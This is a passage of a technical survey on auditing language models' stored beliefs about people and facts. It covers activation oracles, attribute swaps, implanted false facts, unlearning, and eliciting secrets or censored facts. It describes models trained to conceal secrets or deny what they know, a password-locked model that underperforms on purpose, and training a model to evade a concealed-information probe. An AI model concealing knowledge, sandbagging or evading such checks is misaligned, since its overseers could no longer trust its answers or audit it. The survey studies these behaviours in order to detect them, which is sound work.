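Checking against the text may also misclassify some claims. One description wrongly stated that a document mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean name for the Joseon dynasty's official annals. The document was about Korean historical records, so the target may well have linked the two. The claim was false about the text but might still belong on a list of the dynasty's attributes. Published rates of false claims therefore don't directly measure the share of false entries an entity audit would contain.

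Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to the last 50 rounds of training. The judge rewarded claims that the text or its likely continuation supported and penalised those that they contradicted. Using the judge from the start made the descriptions vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. The judge ignored any claim it couldn't check against the text. When a sentence only names a person, the text usually can't be used to check a description of the model's stored beliefs about them, so this training doesn't directly reward describing those beliefs correctly.

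### Trusting claims that recur

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens. They tested this by describing the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

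They also tried using the reconstructor to check claims, by deleting one at a time from a description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

Repeated sampling can filter an oracle's answers in a similar way. Bauer and colleagues put the same question to an oracle ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. On a task where the oracle had to name a hidden word, this raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer that passed. The share of all cases with a correct answer therefore fell from 46.6% to about 18%. An auditor who would rather miss an attribute than report a false one might accept this tradeoff.

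Agreement removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that the verbaliser makes every time. If a verbaliser associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, its descriptions will probably mention Pakistan at every token of the name and in nearly every sample, whatever the target model has learned. A short name also provides only two or three activations. The auditor could read the tokens that follow it as well, but these share much of their information with the name, so they are not independent evidence.

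A verbaliser produces some words regardless of the activation it is given. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on a set of models, each with its own target word for the autoencoder to find. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different target word, while most other words rarely appeared in descriptions of the wrong model. An auditor who found "lawsuit" in four of ten descriptions of a builder would need to know how often it appears for other builders. If it also appears in four of ten descriptions of them, the descriptions are no evidence that the model associates this particular man with a lawsuit.

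## Testing whether the model uses what was read

An attribute can be readable from the activations for a person's name without affecting anything the model writes about them. Activations hold information that might help in many contexts, and any one answer uses only part of it.

Begum's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, *Mechanistic Auditing of Privacy Retention in LLM Summarization*, tested this on two models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models summarised news articles and had to replace a person's name with a placeholder. During this task, a linear method could still recover the person's identity from the models' hidden states. Removing the identity information from the activation used for the next prediction did not make the models worse at writing the placeholder, but it made their predictions much worse when they had to write the real name.

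The real-name condition confirms that the removal worked. Without it, the lack of harm in the placeholder condition could have meant that Begum had missed the information the model was using. The contrast also shows that whether the model uses an attribute depends on the task. Even information the model doesn't use can be a privacy problem. Begum is concerned that if a system exposes activations for safety checks, somebody could recover a name that never appears in the text.

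### Erasing and steering

Begum's test is a form of erasure, which removes whatever part of an activation lies along a chosen direction. If *v* is a direction of length one, perhaps taken from a probe, the auditor replaces the activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*

and lets the model continue. If the answers change, the model was probably using something along *v*. A second probe can often find the same attribute along another direction, so erasure methods usually remove a whole set of directions, chosen so that no linear probe can recover the attribute from what remains. Removing enough of any activation will damage a model, so the auditor should also erase the same number of random directions for comparison.

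Erasure can miss an attribute that the model uses in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Setting one unit to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output. An auditor should therefore try adding information as well as removing it.

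Steering adds information by pushing the activation along the direction:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. Ferrando and colleagues did this when they strengthened a feature for known entities and the model made up an answer about an invented basketball player. Steering shows what a direction can do to the output, which may differ from what it does in normal use. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, point out that most possible interventions give activations values that no input would ever produce. They avoid this by taking the new value from another entity.

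### Swapping one attribute between two entities

A swap is activation patching restricted to a few directions. To change only the country of Paris, the auditor computes

*x*′(Paris) = *x*(Paris) + *P*[*x*(Tokyo) − *x*(Paris)],

where *P* is a matrix that keeps only the directions thought to encode the country. Suppose an activation had three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for Paris and (8, 3, 4) for Tokyo, and the first encoded the country. The swapped activation would be (8, 5, 1). If the choice of directions is right, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French, an example that *SAEBench* (2025) uses. In real models an attribute seldom lines up with single numbers, so researchers have to search for the directions.

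RAVEL is a benchmark for this search. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. Three scores measure success:

- Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value.
- Iso is the share of tests in which the other attributes stay the same.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

A method that changed nothing would score near 100% on Iso and near zero on Cause, so a Disentangle score of about 50% does not show that a method works.

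Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on entities and prompts that it handled well. They swapped parts of the vector at the last token of the entity's name. The table shows the Disentangle scores on entities not used to train the methods.

| What the method swaps | Disentangle |
|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5% |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% |
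| Directions that a linear probe relies on | 48.8% |
| Single numbers, chosen by trying swaps | 52.2% |
| Directions, chosen by trying swaps | 56.5% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing other attributes | 60.1% |

Swapping the directions that a probe relies on did no better than doing nothing. Even the best method, which Huang and colleagues call multi-task distributed alignment search, scored only about ten points higher.

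The results for Nobel laureates show how much success at reading an attribute can differ from success at changing it. The next table compares the probe with the best swap method, both applied to layer 7 and tested on people who were not in their training data.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 78% | 93% |
| Field of the prize | 82% | 58% | 87% |
| Country of birth | 63% | 28% | 89% |
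| Year of the award | 8% | 4% | 84% |
| Year of birth | 1% | 2% | 85% |

The probe identified the country of birth for 63% of the laureates, but swapping it changed the model's answer only 28% of the time. A much less selective method, which swapped the directions along which activations vary most, changed the country 70% of the time but also disturbed other attributes in 78% of the tests. The vector therefore does affect the model's answers about where a person was born, and the 28% rate does not show that the model ignores most of what the probe reads. The difficulty is in changing the country without changing other attributes.

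Even the less selective swap changed birth years only 2% of the time, although the model usually answers questions about these laureates correctly. The information probably reaches the answer by another route, such as earlier tokens in the name. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attributes can be spread over several tokens or layers. Testing probes on people from their training data can also be misleading. On new sentences about those people, the probes identified every attribute perfectly, including birth years, presumably because they had memorised which year went with which person.

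Some attributes are hard to change separately, whatever the method. A city's country and language tend to change together, as do its latitude and longitude, while language and continent can be changed separately. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself links these attributes. If a model works out the language from the country, an audit that lists both may be counting one association twice. Other overlaps are partly due to the wording of the answers. Swapping a city's continent often changed its time zone too, partly because time zone names such as "America/Chicago" begin with the continent.

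Later methods score higher. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to take a description such as "the country of a city" and select both the tokens and the directions to swap. On Llama 3 8B, it averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for the previous best method. For Nobel laureates, the only people in the benchmark, there was almost no gain. The Cause score fell from 56.0% to 55.4%, and the Iso score rose from 93.5% to 95.1%.

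Sun and colleagues warn that such a powerful method might insert information into the model instead of finding what is already there. To control for this, they allowed the method to pair each token with only one other. One version that had scored about 94% by blending activations from many tokens failed completely under this restriction. They also did not give the method the attribute each test question asked about, because it could otherwise have learned to intervene only when a change was wanted.

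Sparse autoencoders have continued to do poorly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes RAVEL's cities, reports how often swaps had the expected result, which in half of the tests was no change. For the country attribute in Gemma 2, the best layer scored 67% with directions found by trying swaps, 65% with individual numbers from the vector and 56% with sparse autoencoder features. Swapping the whole vector scored 57%. A feature that activates on the right cities may therefore be a poor way to change what the model believes about them.

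All of these methods need entities whose attributes the auditor already knows, so, like other kinds of patching, they can't be used to find candidate attributes.

### Dormant pathways

A successful swap does not prove that the model uses what was read, either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can change an answer by activating a pathway that is normally idle. The direction responsible is a mixture of two others: one that differs between the two entities but that no later part of the model uses, and one that could change the output but has the same value for both entities.

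Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris", but it is 0 for both landmarks. Swapping either number alone has no effect. Now suppose the search settles on the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along *v*, so the swap adds

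(4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

to the Colosseum's activation. The second number is now 2, and the model places the Colosseum in Paris. It looks as though *v* encodes the city, yet neither landmark ever activates the number that changed the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models, including for factual recall. They expect them in every feed-forward layer that lies between two components passing the attribute along, because these layers have many directions that don't affect anything downstream. They also show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit used in ROME. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between where tracing located a fact and where editing worked.

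The example suggests two controls. The auditor can remove the part of *v* that has no effect on later layers and repeat the swap with the rest. In the example, only the second number remains, and it is the same for both landmarks, so the effect disappears. If the model really used the direction, the effect would remain. The auditor can also swap the component's whole output. If that has no effect but swapping one direction does, as in the example, the direction is suspect. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream, such as those in RAVEL, are less prone to the illusion than swaps inside a feed-forward block.

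### Findings from random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to give positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases in which methods return plausible findings from networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the findings can't describe learned knowledge.

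The paper recommends running the same analysis on several randomised copies of the model. If *B* is the number of copies, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 20 copies matches the real model, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. The copies need no training, so the test takes little compute even for large models.

In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. In another experiment, closer to an entity audit, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in a small model, Pythia-160m. The vectors that the model looks up for each token, before any layer has run,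 explained about 45% of the variation, and still explained about 38% after random layers had processed them. By the end of the model, the trained layers did clearly better than random ones, but most of what the probe read came from the tokens in the name.

For a person, the equivalent would be a surname whose tokens alone suggest a country. The relevant figure is how much better a probe does on the trained model than on the randomised one. A control task instead keeps the trained model and scrambles the labels to test whether a probe is memorising. An auditor needs both controls, because a probe can pass the control task by relying on the spelling of a name.

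Swaps require the same caution, since earlier work cited in the paper found that methods of this kind can also produce explanations for random networks. A more flexible search increases this risk. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which methods that used non-linear functions improved substantially on earlier ones. Part of that gain may come from reading the model better, and part from being flexible enough to fit almost anything. Running the same search on randomised copies of the model would help show how much comes from each.

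### When a used attribute counts as a belief

A model may use an attribute without treating it as true, for instance when it continues a story in which Marie Curie was born in Paris. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that both marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. For example, economists can offer people bets, but this doesn't work with a model because it can't collect winnings.

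Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a different degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose a probe gives a high truth score to the correct statement "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and an auditor wants to know whether that score reflects a belief.

To meet the accuracy criterion, a probe's scores must match the truth on facts the model has had a good chance to learn. The auditor would test this on many well-documented people, since one birthplace is too little evidence. A probe can pass even if the model is wrong about Curie, because accuracy is judged across all the scores. The criterion is harder to apply to a private individual, because a low score on a true fact might mean either a bad probe or a misinformed model.

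If the scores are coherent, the high score for Warsaw should come with low scores for Paris and for the denial that she was born in Warsaw, and a high score for the statement that she was born in Europe. Many attributes may pass only some of these checks. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can often retrieve a fact in one format but not in another, and scores may also depend on the format.

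Uniformity means that the same representation of truth works across subjects. The probe should also correctly score statements about Curie's prizes and about geography. If it succeeds only on birthplaces, it may be detecting something narrower, such as which cities often appear near a name. This condition is hard to meet, since Orgad and colleagues found that truth probes do not generalise to all tasks.

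The criterion of use requires an intervention. A RAVEL-style swap of Curie's birthplace would show whether the model relies on the birthplace when asked, for example, what language she spoke as a child, but not whether it relies on the truth tag. To test that, the auditor would have to push the activation from "true" towards "false" and check whether the model stops treating Warsaw as her birthplace, with the controls for dormant pathways and random directions.

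### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how closely false facts that researchers put into a model come to resemble its ordinary knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by three methods:

1. Prompting: another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions asserting the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective.
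2. Editing: they changed weights directly with AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, after breaking the fact into single-sentence claims.
3. Training on synthetic documents: a model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned the target on them.

One implanted fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues checked whether the model applied this fact in tasks that didn't mention it. They had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both changed such answers, though less reliably for absurd facts, while editing mostly failed to change them.

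The researchers tested whether models would keep a fact when challenged, comparing prompting with training on synthetic documents. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had it debate a second model that argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. Reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference in a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B.

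One model was trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. This fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, and an audit using only one of these two tests would have missed the failure.

Standard truth probes did not distinguish facts implanted by prompting from facts implanted by training. Slocum and colleagues trained these probes on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Whether a fact was implanted through a prompt or through training documents, the probes usually scored it as true and the fact it replaced as false. The exceptions were the most absurd implanted facts. An auditor who relied on such a probe could therefore mistake a claim merely asserted in the prompt for a lasting belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in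 the prompt?* (2026) found that training a model to accept what its prompt asserts made prompted facts stick better than plain prompting did, but they still gave way under repeated push-back more than facts trained in through documents.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included in the test 20 more facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining topic. This time, they labelled the implanted falsehoods as false. If any single direction distinguished the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, these probes had a good chance of finding it. The table gives the results for facts implanted with synthetic documents.

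| Kind of false fact | Example | Distinguishable from true facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
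| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the fact. Slocum and colleagues examined one of the adversarial probes with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have picked up their style. Including true implanted facts controls for some of this. Without them, probes caught more of the false events from before the training data ended, but still none of the events from after.

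False claims like the one about Johnson are hard to tell from real knowledge, and they are also the most likely to harm a person. If a model has learned from false reports that a builder lost a lawsuit, the claim is specific, unsurprising and consistent with everything else the model has learned. A probe might correctly detect that the model believes it, but the auditor would have to check court records to find out that it is false. The same result is encouraging for researchers who test their methods by training invented attributes into models, because plausible attributes, at least, seem to be reasonable stand-ins for facts that a model learned in the ordinary way.

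## Facts a model conceals or was trained to forget

Reading a model's internals should help most, compared with questioning it, when developers have trained it to withhold or forget a fact. Suppose a model learned about the builder's lawsuit from old news reports, and its developers later trained it not to mention the case. Its answers might look exactly like those of a model trained on nothing about him, even though its activations still reflected the lawsuit.

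### Models trained to keep a secret

To find out which methods uncover a secret, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

- **Secret word.** A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. The word does not appear in its training examples, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
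- **Encoded instruction.** A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard code for text. It follows the instruction, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, but will not reveal it.
- **User's gender.** A version of Gemma 2 9B learned from 500 answers that all suit a woman, or in another version a man. It recommends the daily iron intake for that gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

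A smaller model acted as the auditor. It knew what type of secret to look for, and it received a question, the audited model's reply and the output of one tool. It had one guess, except for the encoded instruction, where it had five and GPT-4 rated how close the best guess was from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for questions that demanded the secret outright, which the audited models usually refused to answer. The last row comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who asked an activation oracle one question about each secret.

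| Method | Reads | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | Output | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| More random sampling | Output | 2% | 23 | 60% |
| Many examples of revealed secrets | Output | 2% | 18 | 56% |
| Model continues a reply already begun | Output | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| Model writes the user's side | Output | 7% | 97 | 98% |
| Noise added to activations | Output | 1% | 17 | 57% |
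| Logit lens | Activations | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | Activations | 3% | 52 | 58% |
| Autoencoder features, described in words | Activations | 1% | 26 | 87% |
| Autoencoder features, as similar tokens | Activations | 3% | 42 | 61% |
| Activation oracle | Activations | 21% | 59 | 97% |

Output-based methods easily performed best on the encoded instruction. The two best methods have the model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question, and its secrecy training seems to affect continuations much less. On the user's gender, where guessing is right half the time, the oracle did about as well as these methods. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma model, so it must have got the gender from the activations rather than from its training.

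Reading activations worked best only in the secret-word case, and the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. The comparison is also slightly uneven because Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 secret words, while Cywiński and colleagues tested three. Having the model continue a reply worked badly on this task because training had suppressed the English word. Success rose noticeably when the researchers prompted for the word in another language.

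Cywiński and colleagues attribute the low scores of the internal methods to the fact that a model can refuse to reveal its secret without computing it. When they asked for a hint instead, the model had to use its secret word. The auditor guessed the word from the hints alone 42% of the time, and about 85% when it also had tokens from the activations. Tokens from the original model, which had no secret, lowered the auditor's success to 30% or less. An auditor reading activations should therefore give the model a task that requires the suspected fact, since a direct question may not bring the fact into the activations.

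These experiments probably overstate how well the internal methods work. In an earlier draft, the researchers had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training of the two Gemma models. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the word unrealistically easy to read. The auditor also knew that there was a secret and what type it was, and the question to the oracle about the word relied on this knowledge. Someone auditing a model's beliefs about a builder would not know whether there was anything to find, or whether to look for a lawsuit or a bankruptcy.

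### Chinese models and censored topics

Commercial models from China are a more realistic case, because their developers trained them to censor certain people and events. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked models questions on 12 topics, including the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the Dalai Lama and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They mainly studied Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refuse some of these questions and give false answers to others.

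They established the facts in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics, answered each question 20 times, and another model split its answers into single claims.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and kept claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and that Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts.

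The Qwen models occasionally answered these questions correctly, so they know at least some of the facts. But the list contains facts about the world, and nobody checked that the models had learned all of them, so a method may fail to elicit a fact because the model doesn't know it.

The table shows the share of facts each method brought out over ten answers per question. A fact counts as brought out if more answers state it than contradict it.

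| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Model continues a reply already begun | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Model writes the user's side | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Model continues plain text, without a chat format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Examples of truthful answers in the prompt | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |
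| Steering activations towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Removing the direction for refusal | 85.7% | 42.5% |

With ordinary questions, a single answer from Qwen3-32B contained 45% of the facts on average and ten answers together contained 69%, so much of what the questions elicited came from repetition. The better methods also reduced falsehoods. For example, adding truthful answers to the prompt as examples cut the share of facts that Qwen3-32B mostly contradicted from 22% to 8%.

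None of the examples or fine-tuning data concerned the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the models. Some methods seem to work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. For example, filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made answers more truthful. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was the best output-based method on all three trained secrets, but here it did worse than asking an ordinary question. An auditor who tried only that method would have greatly underestimated what the models know.

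The last two methods in the table use access to a model's internals to change its answers, which the auditor still reads as ordinary text. One steers the model with a direction associated with truthful statements, and the other alters the weights so that the model can no longer use the direction associated with refusing. Both did about as well as the best prompts on the larger model and worse than plain text on the smaller one. Casademunt and colleagues also looked for censored facts among the features of a sparse autoencoder. Most of the features they examined reflected the words in the text, and they found no evidence that the method was effective.

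The two best prompting methods also worked on much larger censored models. With truthful examples in the prompt, the share of facts recovered from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 26% to 92%. Plain-text continuation raised it from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. Nobody has reported reading these facts from the activations of such large models, but doing so could add little to what prompting already recovers.

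### Probes compared with asking the model to check itself

An auditor may also want to know which of a model's answers are false. Casademunt and colleagues compared two ways to detect false answers. In the first, they showed the censored model its own answer as though another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. In the second, they trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of examples. Each pair contained the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information.

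They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of truthful and untruthful answers that a method classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks the answer as if another had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Model says whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini checks the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |

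Simple prompting beat the probe on the larger model, Qwen3-32B, and about matched it on the smaller one. The probe wrongly flagged 43% of the truthful answers from Qwen3-32B. For the smaller model it wrongly flagged only 3%, but it missed about 31% of the false answers. The probe takes less compute than prompting because the model doesn't have to write a verdict on each answer. It also worked on censored topics it had never trained on, which suggests that the activations distinguish true from false there. However, a flag shows only that an answer is false, so the auditor still has to find the fact that the model is withholding.

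The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When asked directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies, the smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

### Recognising the true detail among decoys

Police in some countries use the Concealed Information Test to check whether a suspect recognises a detail that only someone involved in the crime would know. The examiner reads out the true detail among plausible alternatives and measures whether the suspect's body reacts more strongly to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to a model's activations in a method called Probe of Internal Recognition.

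The auditor first collects multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each one, the auditor records the activation at the last token of every option and computes

*w* = average over questions of [*x*(right option) − average of *x*(decoys)],

where *x* is an activation from a middle layer. The direction *w* captures how the model represents an option that it takes to be right, compared with the others. For a new question, the score of option *j* is *w* · *x*(*j*), and the option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise.

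Suppose an auditor asks the model which of four firms sued the builder, and the firms score 5, 2, 2 and 0. If the model names the firm that scored 0, its answer scores 5 below the top firm. A large gap suggests that the model is hiding an answer. If the scores were 2, 2, 1 and 1, the model probably wouldn't know the answer.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions whose answers they knew. The method identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance was 0.25. On questions the models did not know, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, so the wording of some options must have revealed the answer. As few as ten known questions were enough to calibrate the method for Gemma 2 9B. Pushing the activations of a wrong option along the direction *w* made that model choose it 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.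 This is evidence that the model uses *w*.

The method also worked on models that conceal without being instructed to. One was a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to perform well only after a password. It recognised the right option 93% of the time even when it answered wrongly. Dingeto also tested how well this model's activations separated concealed answers from unknown ones, compared with strong output-based measures such as confidence. Activations reached an AUC of 0.892, outputs 0.845, and the two combined 0.929. Outputs did well here because the model gave its false answers with low confidence. According to Dingeto, when a model conceals confidently, outputs become almost useless but activations keep most of their value.

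The auditor has to supply the options, as with other probes that rank candidates. For open questions, Dingeto tried to avoid this limit by using answers sampled from the model as candidates, including answers sampled when it was not concealing. On a model trained to conceal, the method picked the right candidate 74% of the time, but a classifier that used only the candidates' text was right 68% of the time. The test questions covered general and scientific knowledge, so the method's accuracy on facts about individual people is unknown.

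A developer can train a model to evade the test. Dingeto trained a model to conceal its answers while shrinking the differences that the method relies on, and recognition fell to the level found for questions whose answers the model didn't know. The model still answered correctly when given its trigger. A negative result is therefore informative only if nobody has trained the model to evade the test.

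### Erased or only silenced

Recognition also falls when developers train a model to forget certain facts, which is called unlearning. The aim is to make the model behave as if it had never learned those facts, without retraining it from scratch. One common method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the model to make the answers it should forget less likely. Another, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the model's activations on the chosen subject towards a random direction.

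When Dingeto applied RMU to Gemma 2 9B, recognition of answers on the targeted subjects fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. The unlearning also affected subjects it was supposed to leave alone. In a run that targeted only cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Dingeto treats the difference between concealed and unlearned answers as a way to tell hiding from erasure. But RMU is designed to scramble activations, so a method that reads activations could miss facts that are still in the weights.

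Researchers have doubted for some time that unlearning fully removes facts. In 2024, Patil, Hase and Bansal used the logit lens to recover supposedly deleted facts from the middle layers of an edited model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) summarise this and later work, including studies of model weights, in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. In one of these studies, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly the last feed-forward blocks used their stored vectors but left the vectors intact. If the same happened when a model was trained to forget the builder's lawsuit, the model would stop mentioning the lawsuit but still store it.

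### Checking the tests on known cases

A test for erasure is hard to trust unless someone has tried it on a model whose facts are known to be present but silenced. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models. He invented 156 people, each with one of 12 birth cities, and taught small versions of GPT-2 and Qwen3 about 108 of them. The models then had to forget 48. For comparison, he prepared two other kinds of model:

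- A never-taught model, which he trained in the same way but without the 48 people.
- A silenced model, in which unlearning could change only the upper layers. Its lower layers computed exactly what they had before, so the facts were certainly still there.

The two models' answers to questions about the 48 people barely distinguished them, with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58, including when the questions were paraphrased. Linear probes and the logit lens separated the models clearly. So did a relearning test, which fine-tunes a model on facts about half of the forgotten people and measures how much its answers about the other half improve.

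Kaleem showed that the three tests can detect silenced facts, then applied them to models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The table gives the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each figure compares a model with the model that was never taught the facts, so 0.5 means the test found no difference.

| Test | Silenced model | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
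| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probe detected little or no trace of the facts after unlearning with either RMU or NPO. Yet the models relearned the facts faster than a model that had never been taught them, which suggests that something about these people remained in the weights. The evidence is strong for RMU but weaker for NPO, because Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model and could not measure how much the result varied by chance. Even so, a fall in recognition like the one in Dingeto's experiment shows only that the activations no longer reveal an answer, and Dingeto acknowledges that some unlearned knowledge can return after light fine-tuning.

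The test that flagged every unlearned model in Kaleem's study measured the probability of the right city rather than activations. In GPT-2, the model never taught the facts typically gave the right city a probability of about 1 in 8,000, while the model unlearned with NPO gave it less than 1 in 100 trillion. A model that had never learned where someone was born would not be expected to make the true city so improbable, so a probability that low is evidence of suppression. Some of the difference reflected general damage, since probabilities also fell for people no model had learned about, but they fell further for the people the model was trained to forget.

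This result is encouraging for auditors who can get token probabilities but not activations. They would still need a comparable model that had never learned the fact, which usually does not exist for a commercial system. Kaleem's models were also tiny, and every fact was a single token, so the pattern may differ for longer, more complicated facts in a large model.

### Measuring how deep the forgetting goes

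Lee and colleagues measure erasure with activation patching between models. Their method uses the original model, the unlearned model and a retained model, which is one that trained without the facts to be forgotten. At each layer, it takes the activations at the positions where the answer is about to appear and inserts them into the original model. It then records how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. The result for one layer is

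erasure = drop with the unlearned model's activations / drop with the retained model's activations,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the unlearned model's activations hurt the prediction as much as those of a model that never learned the fact, erasure at that layer is 1. If they do no harm, it is 0. A weighted average over the layers that carry the fact gives the Unlearning Depth Score.

In one example, a model had been trained to avoid the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retained model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.299, so the erasure score was 0.299/1.299, or 0.23. The score across all layers was 0.209, which means most of the fact was still recoverable. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 for the same fact, so an auditor relying on it would have wrongly certified the fact as deleted. Lee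 and colleagues think unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the original model's later layers could still decode but the lens could not.

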